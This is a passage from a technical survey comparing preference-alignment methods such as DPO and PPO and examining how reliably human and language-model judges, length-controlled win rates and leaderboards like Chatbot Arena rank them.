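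Each reward model also ranked 20 existing chat models. How closely its ranking matched the human one had almost no correlation with how well the reward model worked as a source of training labels, so a reward model that ranks finished systems as people do may still be a bad target for optimisation. Accuracy on individual pairs of answers was a much better predictor. However, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive relation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the model trained on it, and Lambert likewise treats any reward model as at best correlated with performance in real use.

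*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) shows how fragile a ranking from a gold model can be. It compares two kinds of judge for creative writing, one that gives its verdict directly and one that reasons in writing first. The 32-billion-parameter gold model was trained on votes on Reddit stories and agreed with 79% of held-out votes. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size. But when the judges supplied labels for online DPO, training on the direct judges' labels led to stories with higher gold ratings in seven of eight settings.

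Raychev and colleagues then had a different, much larger model compare 80 pairs of stories, 40 from each of two of those settings. On the usual Elo scale, the gold model's ratings imply that the direct judges' stories should win about 69% of comparisons in one setting and 82% in the other. With the larger model, they won 17 of 40 (43%) and 25 of 40 (63%). Raychev and colleagues call the check inconclusive, and it has too few pairs to establish the opposite ranking. Still, a lead as large as the gold model's ratings imply should have been easier to see.

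One possible explanation is that the gold model was itself a direct judge, from the same Qwen3 family as the judges it evaluated. In one setting, 94% of the highly rated stories opened with the same line. No people read these stories for the study, so it does not show whether readers would have agreed with the gold model's ratings.

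## DPO against PPO, from film-review sentiment to chat

Moving from an exactly measurable objective to human preferences often changes the training data as well as the reward. In a sentiment experiment, the starting model can generate all the training outputs, whereas developers working with human comparisons often use a fixed public dataset of another model's outputs. A method that performs poorly when trained on another model's outputs could therefore win on sentiment and lose on chat. Since 2023, researchers have compared DPO with PPO on sentiment, summaries, dialogue and programming, and the same method has not always won.

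### Film reviews

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO with a test on film reviews. They fine-tuned a large version of GPT-2 on reviews, then trained it to continue openings of two to eight tokens positively, with a public sentiment classifier as the true reward. The fine-tuned model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. The classifier ordered all six pairs in each set of four, which gave 150,000 comparisons with no labelling errors.

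DPO trained directly on these pairs. One version of PPO used a reward model fitted to the same pairs, and another received the true scores from the classifier. The second version was run with both a standard software library and a custom implementation, which was tuned further.

They made 22 runs, including some simpler baselines, and varied how far each method could move from the starting model. After every 100 training steps, they measured the average true reward and the KL divergence. The better method on this test earns more reward at the same divergence.

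DPO earned the most reward at every KL divergence. It even beat PPO runs that used the true scores, which errors in a reward model can't explain. DPO and PPO have the same optimum in theory, and no method can earn more than that optimum at the same divergence, so PPO must have fallen short as an optimiser. The experiment isolates how well a method optimises, as supporters of exact objectives would want. But it tested only two implementations of PPO with the true reward, and the team that ran them was proposing DPO as a replacement.

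### Summaries and dialogue

For summaries of Reddit posts, Rafailov and colleagues trained a six-billion-parameter model using human comparisons of summaries from a different, similarly trained model. GPT-4 then compared each method's output with a human-written summary. DPO won 61% of the time and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token. At higher temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the untrained model, while DPO's was much steadier. DPO also led on news articles, which neither method had trained on, by 36% to 26%.

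People then compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's and preferred DPO's 58% of the time. With 272 responses, the standard error is about 3 points if the responses were independent, so the lead is probably real.

GPT-4's result for the same comparison depended on the prompt. DPO won 47% of the time when the prompt asked only which summary covered the main points better, and 54% when it also asked for conciseness. Rafailov and colleagues used the second prompt for their main results because GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did under the first. Yet GPT-4's choices matched individual human judgements slightly more often under the first prompt (70% against 67%), even though that prompt put PPO ahead overall and people preferred DPO.

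The dialogue experiment did not compare DPO with PPO. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat an untrained model. They used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO, partly because both optimise the same reward, and DPO did as well or better. The sentiment test therefore correctly predicted one preference result, the ranking of DPO and PPO on summaries.

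### Better-tuned PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, noticed that DPO was winning on academic benchmarks while the best-known commercial assistants used PPO. They suspected that academic versions of PPO were poor, and improved their own by normalising the advantages (the amounts by which rewards exceed the value function's predictions), using much larger batches, and letting the reference model slowly follow the model being trained.

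They tested each step on Anthropic's dialogue data with a seven-billion-parameter model and on APPS, a set of programming problems, with a 34-billion-parameter model. For dialogue, a reward model not used in training scored the answers. The programming score is the percentage of problems, at each of three difficulty levels, for which at least one of five programs passed every test. "Repeated DPO" labels new outputs from the model itself, using a reward model for dialogue and the test cases for programming.

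| Method | Dialogue score | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| DPO | 0.611 | – | – | – |
| Repeated DPO | 0.678 | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| With normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| With a moving reference as well | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

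Even basic PPO beat both forms of DPO on dialogue, and tuning barely changed its score. On programming, basic PPO did far worse than repeated DPO, but fully tuned PPO easily beat repeated DPO. Programming, the exactly measurable objective, therefore predicted the dialogue ranking only when PPO was carefully tuned.

GPT-4's ratings matched the dialogue ranking. It rated PPO's answers better than ordinary DPO's in 42% of comparisons, worse in 30%, and tied in the rest. PPO's lead over repeated DPO was smaller, at 36% to 28%.

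PPO's advantage on APPS also depended on model size. It beat repeated DPO at all three model sizes and all three difficulty levels, but at seven billion parameters it scored slightly below plain supervised fine-tuning. Model size mattered in Li's mathematics tests too, where online training took the lead only once the model wrote enough correct answers to learn from.

The gap between DPO and PPO was widest on CodeContests, a harder programming set. Ordinary DPO, trained on the dataset's correct and incorrect programs, produced a model that solved no test problems and wrote meaningless fragments. Supervised fine-tuning solved 15.2% of the problems, repeated DPO 3.2% and PPO 22.4%. Ordinary DPO's score of zero suggests that its training broke down, so other settings might have given a less extreme result.

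Sentiment and programming are both exact objectives, yet they put these two methods in opposite orders.

### Five datasets with the same starting model

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled comparison. They trained Tulu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter chat model, with both methods on five preference datasets. Both methods used the same comparisons, up to 60,908, and every model was tested on 11 benchmarks. The table gives average scores for programming, instruction following, and all six benchmark categories.

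| Dataset | Programming, DPO | Programming, PPO | Instructions, DPO | Instructions, PPO | Overall, DPO | Overall, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 42.4 | 46.4 | 46.7 | 47.4 | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 45.9 | 46.4 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Helpful/harmless | 44.2 | 45.9 | 46.6 | 47.0 | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 39.0 | 45.6 | 48.4 | 47.4 | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 45.9 | 47.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

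PPO has a higher overall score than DPO on all five datasets, but its average lead is only 0.7 points, and on the helpful/harmless data it is 0.1. PPO also scores higher on programming on all five, by 2.9 points on average. On following instructions, PPO scores higher on three datasets and lower on two, with an average lead of 0.1 points, so the method that was better at programming was also better at following instructions on only three of the five datasets. PPO scores 2.5 points lower on truthfulness.

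The instruction score combines two versions of AlpacaEval, which a language model judges, with IFEval, where a program checks explicit requirements such as length. PPO led DPO by an average of 3.4 points on the newer AlpacaEval and tended to do better on the older one too. Its lead on the combined score was only 0.1, so it must have trailed on IFEval. During longer PPO training, some model-judged scores, such as AlpacaEval, kept improving while IFEval and GSM8K scores fell.

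Some of PPO's lead in reasoning may have little to do with preferences. Ivison and colleagues found that the PPO models were far more likely to work through a problem in steps before answering, even without examples showing them how. That helps with mathematics, but it wouldn't obviously make readers like the chat answers more.

The dataset affected scores more than the method did. In a separate test of DPO on 14 datasets, overall scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The largest gap between PPO and DPO on the same data was 1.2 points.

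### How a fixed dataset can hold DPO back

The usual explanation for DPO's weaker results is poor coverage, which means the training data include too few of the outputs a good model would write. DPO's loss depends only on the outputs in its pairs, so it doesn't directly constrain any others. If the data contain few good outputs, DPO mostly learns which of two mediocre ones is better.

DPO's loss can fall even when both outputs in a pair become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls more. The lost probability moves to outputs that nobody has compared, which may be good or bad. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that no theory guarantees a higher expected reward when the loss falls.

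Xu and colleagues illustrate this with three possible answers. The starting model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third, and the only comparison in the data prefers the first to the second. If $a$ and $b$ are the trained model's probabilities for those two, DPO's loss is

$$\log\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The third answer does not appear in the formula. With $\beta=0.1$, a sensible model with $a=0.9$ and $b=0.1$ has a loss of 0.59. A model with $a=0.1$ and $b=0.001$ has a lower loss, 0.49, although it gives the untested third answer about 90% of the time. PPO would not converge to that model, because its KL penalty is infinite for an answer the starting model never gives.

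They then trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, leaving many pairs out of the data. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from moving towards them, and PPO learned the best response to each prompt. This toy test correctly predicted that PPO would do better than DPO on real data.

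Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that the three-answer example relies on preferences without any randomness and on arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward. They prove a similar result without those assumptions. If $\mu$ is the distribution that the training outputs came from, coverage means that for some constant $C$,

$$\max_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\le C$$

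DPO is guaranteed to find the optimal policy only if this condition holds for every possible model $\pi$. Since a model could put all its probability on one output, every output must have a probability of at least $1/C$ in the data. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of one half has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, so $C$ would have to be at least $10^{30}$. Online training with a reward model and a KL penalty needs the condition only for models within a limited KL divergence of the starting model, where $C$ can be much smaller.

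The proof also suggests a fix that needs no new preference labels. Song and colleagues kept DPO's fixed pairs but added a KL penalty measured on fresh outputs from the current model. This hybrid beat plain DPO on Reddit summaries and on chat benchmarks, so at least part of DPO's weakness comes from training without the current model's outputs.

Differences in coverage fit the change of winner well. In the film-review test, the starting model wrote four continuations per opening to form the pairs, which is close to the best case for DPO. For summaries, the pairs came from a similar model, and DPO still won. On CodeContests, they came from an outside collection of programs, and DPO failed completely.

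### Closing the gap in the data

If mismatched data are the problem, DPO should improve when the data better match the model. Xu and colleagues tested this on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Their starting model was trained on a different instruction dataset. The helpfulness scores are relative to a publicly released model, and higher is better.

| Training | Helpfulness | Safe answers (%) |
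|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −2.62 | 41.6 |
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers | −1.62 | 71.8 |
| Repeated DPO, fourth round | −2.96 | 99.9 |
| PPO | 1.69 | 99.5 |
| PPO after the same fine-tuning | 4.47 | 99.6 |

Fine-tuning on the dataset's own safe answers made DPO both safer and more helpful. Repeated rounds of new answers made it as safe as PPO, but it remained much less helpful. Removing noisy pairs also helped. When Xu and colleagues also dropped the pairs in which both answers were unsafe, helpfulness rose to 2.46, higher than PPO without the extra fine-tuning, but only 80.8% of answers were safe. Some of DPO's weakness therefore came from the content of the preference labels rather than from which outputs they covered.

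Tajwar and colleagues varied the match between data and model more systematically. They added a harder version of their shortest-response task, in which 95% of the training responses were artificially short and only 5% came from the starting model. Frequent fresh sampling gave PPO an even larger advantage in this version than in the original.

They also compared offline DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. DPO did much better on both versions of the shortest-response task. When the goal was an average length, which the starting model already produced, the two methods did about equally well. On full preference data (AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback), DPO again raised the gold reward much more than supervised fine-tuning did. DPO's advantage on full preference data was therefore predictable from the shortest-response task but not from the average-length task.

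On the difficult length tasks, DPO trained on fresh samples (online DPO) learned faster than PPO and did better in the end. This suggests that DPO's weakness is its fixed data, not its loss. Tajwar and colleagues caution that online DPO won't always beat PPO. Their tests of fresh sampling on AlpacaFarm used two other methods, so those tests can't confirm that online DPO outperforms PPO.

### The same data in a different order

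*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, a Google DeepMind study by Tang, Guo and colleagues, gives the strongest evidence that coverage does not fully explain the gap. It used IPO both online and offline with the same loss, so only the source of the outputs differed. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" model labelled the data and evaluated the results.

Tang and colleagues saved every pair the online run produced, shuffled the pairs and trained a new model on them offline. The outputs and labels were exactly the same as in the online run, so the coverage was the same. On most of the four datasets, the new model did little better than ordinary offline training. It came close to the online result only on the Chatbot Arena data. Heavy shuffling hurt performance while light shuffling did not, so it matters whether an output is close to what the model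 would write at that stage of training.

They also built a dataset of output pairs from the finished online model, which were much better than the original ones. Offline training on these pairs only slightly improved on the starting model. Pairs helped more when at least one output came from the starting model. So good outputs in a dataset are not enough if the model being trained would seldom write anything similar.

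Coverage explained more of the gap in some conditions. When simple fine-tuning on the better of two outputs replaced IPO, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. With a model 16 times as large, the shuffled data closed much of the gap on two of the three tasks, while ordinary offline training caught up more slowly. The largest model had 11 billion parameters, so coverage may account for more of the gap in today's much larger models.

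This study had no simple exact test that could have predicted the results of its larger ones. But Tang and colleagues did answer the common objection that the losing method had poor settings. Offline training lost even though they tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for it and kept one fixed set for the online runs.

### Judging may be easier than writing

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) say that online methods such as PPO robustly beat offline methods such as DPO in practice. They find this puzzling because PPO's reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO and nobody labels PPO's fresh samples, so the extra steps can only lose information. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, online and offline training have the same optima, however much data there is and whatever it covers. The critical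 assumption is that the policy and the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions.

To find out why, they trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used DPO's loss for both online and offline training, so differences between PPO and DPO as optimisers could not affect the results. They found evidence that neither better regularisation, nor the computational benefits of fresh sampling, nor a reward model's ability to learn from a wider range of data is the whole explanation.

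Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that recognising a good output is often simpler than writing one. On this account, a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from the comparisons, and online training then only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rules. DPO has to learn the more complicated policy directly. They present this as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

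If they are right, the ranking should depend on how much harder it is to write a good answer than to judge one. A short positive phrase about a film is easy to write and easy to recognise, so online training should add little on the sentiment task. A good summary is harder to write than to judge, and the gap may be wider for a long answer to a difficult question. The coverage explanation leads to a similar prediction, but more varied data would help if coverage were the cause, whereas it would not make writing as easy as judging. A laboratory could separate the two explanations by running a sentiment test with pairs from an unrelated model. If DPO lost its lead, the data would be the cause.

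### Baselines and judges

PPO's tuning explains part of the change since 2023. In Xu and colleagues' programming tests, tuning PPO improved its results by more than most differences between methods, and Rafailov and colleagues had no PPO dialogue model that worked. However, good settings for one base model may not work as well with others. In the Interconnects newsletter post *RLHF roundup*, one of the researchers behind *Unpacking DPO and PPO* wrote that early attempts to use PPO with other base models had gone less well than with Llama 2.

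The same post describes the study's PPO models as "extremely yappy and a little unhinged", even though they scored highly on the version of AlpacaEval that adjusts for length. PPO's lead on that benchmark may therefore overstate how much people would prefer its answers. GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake with summaries when, given the simpler prompt, it ranked PPO's above the DPO summaries that people preferred.

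### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) still cites the 2023 results as evidence that PPO does worse than DPO, although the later, better-tuned comparisons found the reverse.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes the mixed results to coverage. It recommends DPO when the preference data are varied and high-quality, and PPO when they are limited and the developer can afford four to eight times the training cost. That advice follows from the theory. The paper also cites Ivison and colleagues as showing that DPO can match PPO with high-quality data, but their table gives little support for this. PPO's overall lead was as large on UltraFeedback, the best dataset, as on any other, and smallest on the helpful/harmless data.

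*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that DPO and RLHF share an optimum only under an implicit assumption. When that assumption fails, DPO optimises improvement over the starting model, which can leave the trained model favouring the worse answer. For example, if a model gives the rejected answer 90% of the time and the preferred one 10%, moving to 70% and 30% lowers DPO's loss even though the rejected answer is still more likely. A sentiment test might not reveal this problem if the starting model already writes plenty of positive text.

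Fresh data also helped DPO outside language. In *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which trains image generators, online DPO beat offline DPO on all five metrics, by 3 to 19 points. Supervised fine-tuning did better offline on all five, because the dataset's preferred images were generally better than those the model generated during training. Offline fine-tuning also beat offline DPO on four metrics. Whether fresh samples help therefore depends on how the method uses them and how good they are.

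Most recent work compares online with offline training rather than PPO with DPO, because developers can also run DPO on fresh outputs. Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO performed about as well as GRPO on mathematics. In Spangher and colleagues' large comparison, DPO with newly collected preferences ranked above PPO on summaries and dialogue. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) uses three rounds of DPO as its strong baseline and looks for an offline method that can compete with it.

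The evidence now favours well-tuned PPO over DPO trained on a fixed dataset, by a wide margin on difficult programming problems and a narrow one on general chat benchmarks. Repeated or online DPO removes much of the difference in dialogue but did not in Xu and colleagues' programming tests. The original sentiment result may well be correct for data generated by the starting model, but it predicted results on other data poorly. The evidence on chat comes from reward models and automatic judges. In these studies, people compared DPO's outputs directly with PPO's only for Reddit summaries, in 2023, and they preferred DPO's.

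## How precisely can a ranking on human preferences be measured?

The one direct human comparison of DPO and PPO in those studies used 272 responses. A human ranking based on so few judgements has a lot of error, and the four views also disagree about how much this matters. If an exact objective fails to predict the human ranking, the human ranking may have the methods in the wrong order by chance. If the two rankings agree, both tests may be biased toward something that has little to do with which method is better, such as long answers.

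### Sampling error

A win rate $p$ from $n$ independent prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Near 50%, that is about 3.5 percentage points with 200 prompts and 1.8 points with 805, the number in AlpacaFarm. The difference between two methods' win rates has a standard error about 1.4 times as large, because both win rates contribute error. In AlpacaFarm's human results, PPO led best-of-n by 4.4 points with a standard error of about 2.5, so the difference is not quite significant at the usual 5% level.

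To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of $\delta$ at the 5% level, a researcher needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

comparisons for each method. The last column of the table assumes a judge who picks the better answer 70% of the time and makes independent errors.

| True gap between methods | Comparisons per method, perfect judge | Comparisons per method, judge right 70% of the time |
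|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 2,450 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 9,800 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 61,000 |

The judge's errors shrink the measured gaps between methods, as AlpacaFarm's random flips do. If the judge is right with probability $q$, each measured gap is $2q-1$ times the true gap. At 70% accuracy, a true 10-point lead shrinks to 4 points, and the researcher needs 6.25 times as many comparisons to detect it.

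In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues paid crowd workers $242 to evaluate one model on all 805 instructions. At that price, 9,800 comparisons cost about $2,900. The laboratory with ten methods would therefore pay roughly $29,000 to resolve gaps of 2 points, even if its annotators made no mistakes.

Testing two finalists against each other takes fewer comparisons than testing each against a fixed baseline. If A beats the baseline 51% of the time and B beats it 49% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies that A beats B 52% of the time. Detecting A's advantage over B takes about 4,900 comparisons in total when they are compared directly, and about 19,600 when each is compared with the baseline.

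### How error limits the correlation

Sampling error also puts a ceiling on how well any other test can appear to predict human preferences. Suppose the true win rates of a group of methods have a standard deviation of $s$ and each measured win rate has an error of $e$. Even an exact objective that predicted the true win rates perfectly would, on average, have a correlation of only about

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}}$$

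with the measured ones. (This holds for ordinary correlations of scores, but rank correlations shrink in much the same way.)

If the methods' true win rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, the ceiling on the correlation is 0.65 with 200 prompts and 0.86 with 805. A correlation of 0.6 with 200 prompts would therefore be close to the ceiling, though a reader might mistake it for a partial failure to transfer. If the standard deviation is 15 points, as it might be on a leaderboard that mixes weak and strong chatbots, the ceiling is 0.97 even with 200 prompts.

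Sampling error weakens some of the evidence that no stable ranking exists. In Spangher and colleagues' study, the win rates of the nine best methods on summaries had a standard deviation of 3.2 points, while sampling error alone would produce about 3.4 with 200 prompts per method. Apart from IPO's large fall, the low correlation between these methods' win rates on the two tasks could therefore be mostly noise.

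### How often people agree

In AlpacaFarm, one crowd worker matched the majority of three others 66% of the time, against 65% for the simulated evaluator. Suppose that one answer in each pair is better and that every worker independently picks it with probability $q$. The majority of three is then right with probability $M=q^3+3q^2(1-q)$, and a fourth worker agrees with it with probability

$$qM+(1-q)(1-M)$$

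This equals 66% when $q$ is about 0.74, so a true 10-point lead would appear as about 4.8 points. But people may also disagree because they want different things. In that case the votes contain no error, and the share of people who prefer each answer is what the laboratory wants to know. Agreement rates can't show whether people disagree because of error or because they want different things.

Agreement also depends on which workers the researchers select. Dubois and colleagues tested 34 crowd workers and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own labels more than 70% of the time. They later removed one worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. Removing that worker was reasonable quality control, but it made the human labels a little more like GPT-4's, and GPT-4 powered five of the 13 simulated annotators.

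### Length as a shared bias

AlpacaFarm's crowd workers chose the longer answer 62% of the time, and its simulated annotators did so 64% of the time. The crowd workers chose the answer with a list 69% of the time, and the simulated annotators 63%. Dubois and colleagues rightly took this as a sign that the simulation matches human taste, but it also means that a method could win with both groups by writing longer answers.

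One of their results suggests how much the length of answers can matter. In human evaluation, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with PPO had a higher win rate than ChatGPT, 55.1% to 52.9%. The researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and they think this explains the surprising order. On AlpacaEval, which uses slightly different simulated annotators, ChatGPT without the limit scored 89% and the PPO model 44%.

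If length accounts for half the variation in methods' scores on each of two tests, and the other half is unrelated, the scores will still have a correlation of 0.5. A researcher might conclude that the first test partly predicts helpfulness, when it only predicts which methods write long answers. The correlation would vanish if every method wrote answers of the same length.

Preferring a longer answer is reasonable when the extra length contains useful detail. AlpacaEval at first did not correct for length because people, like its judge, preferred longer answers. It added a correction after developers' models began to exploit the judge's preference more than people's own preference would probably have allowed.

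### What length control corrects

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe the correction. For each model $m$, they fit a formula to the judge's past choices that predicts its chance of beating the baseline on instruction $x$:

$$P(m\text{ wins})=\sigma\!\left(\theta_m+\phi_m\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta\text{length}}{\text{sd}}\right)+\psi_m\gamma_x\right)$$

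Here $\theta_m$ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction and $\psi_m$ is how strongly that difficulty affects the model. The middle term is the effect of length. The tanh flattens out, so the hundredth extra sentence adds less than the first. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the model's predictions over all 805 instructions with the middle term set to zero.

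If two models are equally good but one writes answers one standard deviation longer, the longer answers win 68% of the time when $\phi_m=1$. The length-corrected win rate is 50%.

When the same GPT-4 model was prompted to be either concise or detailed, its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% without the length correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% with it. The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Open models trained with RLHF fell furthest in the ranking, as one would expect if their developers had been optimising for a judge that favours length.

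Length still has some influence on corrected win rates. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing only the length instructions moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%. That 6-point range is larger than many gaps between alignment methods.

The corrected figure and people's votes also measure different things. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compares human and automatic win rates for three kinds of GPT-4 response.

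| Response | People (%) | Judge, uncorrected (%) | Judge, length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Quality-enhanced | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

The uncorrected judge ranks the three kinds of response in the same order as people do. The length-controlled judge swaps the top two and rates the concise responses far higher than people do. The paper instead compares each response with a baseline answer of similar length. With this method, people preferred the concise responses 29.6% of the time, and the judge's rate was within about a percentage point of the human rate for all three kinds. Matching real answers by length seems to work better here than adjusting the scores afterwards, but it requires baseline answers at several lengths.

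To test whether rankings on an exact objective predict more than a preference for longer responses, a laboratory should report win rates both with and without length control. If the rankings correlate with human preferences only without length control, response length probably explains the correlation.

### Language-model judges and human votes

Automatic judges make large samples affordable, and *Judge's Verdict* (2025) measures how closely 54 models agree with people when used as judges. It uses Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Over 1,994 items, people had an average kappa of 0.801 with one another. Many models agreed with people about as closely, including GPT-4.5 at 0.806 and the open Llama 3.1 70B at 0.798. Such high agreement between people suggests that the items had fairly clear answers.

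Votes on open-ended chat are much harder to match. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five models judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons that users had already voted on. The comparisons covered nine chat systems in 33 pairs, and each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders. The table gives each judge's kappa with the human votes and its rank correlation with the human ranking. The last two columns cover the 23 pairs with the clearest human preference. One shows how many of the judge's statistically significant verdicts matched that preference, and the other how many pairs the judge could not reliably match to it with up to 100 comparisons.

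| Judge | Kappa | Rank correlation | Significant verdicts that matched people | Pairs that never settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.97 | 22 of 23 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 22 of 23 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 17 of 19 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 15 of 17 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.22 | 7 of 14 | 16 |

Han and Kim had predicted that rankings would stay stable despite low agreement on single comparisons. They set a threshold of 0.8 for the median Kendall's tau. Kendall's tau is another rank correlation, equal to the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reverse order. The median was 0.67, which means that six of the 36 pairs of systems were in the wrong order.

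The low kappas exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Han and Kim excluded users' ties but let the judges declare them, so every tie a judge declared counted as a disagreement. Kappa is also a poor measure of how well a judge ranks systems. Flash-Lite had a kappa of only 0.30, yet its ranking was nearly the same as people's because its errors mostly averaged out. Flash-Lite and Haiku needed only 25 comparisons to reproduce the human preference in 22 of the 23 pairs, whereas human votes needed 50 or more in eight pairs. A well-matched judge can therefore be less noisy than individual voters.

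More comparisons didn't solve the problem for the other three judges. Han and Kim found that these judges systematically favored particular developers. For example, Luna scored Anthropic's systems 25 points higher on a 100-point scale than voters did. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result. The larger Claude models did worse than the smaller Haiku, so a laboratory can't assume that the most capable model will judge most like its users.

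Checking one judge against another is only a partial safeguard. Haiku and Flash-Lite come from different companies, yet each reached one wrong conclusion, and it was the same one. Requiring agreement with Luna removed most of Luna's mistakes but allowed a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs. A small set of human labels would show more directly which judge matches human preferences poorly.

Different judges also tend to disagree with people on the same comparisons. The three cheaper judges all disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of comparisons, against an expected 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. One vote per comparison isn't enough to tell whether the judges share a bias or the voter made a choice that most readers would reject. Han and Kim also cite a study by Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, in which voters sided with the judges only 60.6% of the time when all twelve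 judges agreed.

According to Arena (2026), that study's main finding is that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. It is uncertain how general this self-preference is. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) corrected a flaw in how earlier studies measured it, and only 51% of the earlier findings stayed significant. Self-preference should matter less when comparing alignment methods, because the trained models usually share one starting model. Their answers still differ in length, because methods that learn from preferences tend to lengthen answers by different amounts.

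When questions have correct answers, researchers can check judges' rankings of models against the models' accuracy. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) did this on five benchmarks, including GSM8K, with 10 to 27 models and five judges. The judges compared pairs of answers without seeing the answer key, and the resulting rankings agreed closely with the rankings by accuracy (Kendall's tau above 0.79).

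In about 60% of their pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judges could not choose by accuracy and relied on superficial cues. Rankings from these pairs alone still correlated with accuracy (tau = 0.68). Among those models, then, the ones that solved more problems also wrote answers that looked better. A judge could agree with an exact objective largely because of presentation, and the agreement might disappear for a method that improves presentation without improving accuracy.

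### Public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena has collected millions of votes, far more than any comparison of alignment methods, but its top models' scores can still be very close. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the votes that most influenced the ranking. Removing two of them, 0.003% of the data in one release, changed the top-ranked model. This is a worst case, since removing two random votes would almost never matter. MT-Bench's rankings were more robust, probably because it uses expert annotators and carefully written prompts. Rankings from language-model judges were about as fragile as those from people.

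Arena now also publishes provisional scores from a reward model trained on its users' votes. To test the reward model, the company trained it on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The rank correlation between these scores and the eventual human scores was above 0.98. Arena reports that the reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than leading general-purpose models do. The 2024 Interconnects post similarly remarked that reward models did much better than language models asked to pick a winner.

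In head-to-head comparisons, the system identified the better model more than 90% of the time when the two were more than 10 Arena points apart. Human votes could not distinguish models within 5 points of each other. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 5-point lead wins 50.7% of the time, and detecting that lead would take about 38,000 direct votes.

A correlation of 0.98 across a leaderboard doesn't guarantee a similar correlation across alignment methods. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on search systems, points out that adding systems of very different quality raises the correlation even if a judge can't distinguish the best ones. AlpacaEval's length-controlled scores range from about 6% for Alpaca 7B to 50% for the baseline, whereas methods applied to the same starting model often differ by only a few points.

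Leaderboard entries may differ from the models that developers release. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta's experimental Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena added the public version as a separate entry and said Meta should have made the customization clearer.

### Reweighting benchmarks to predict preferences

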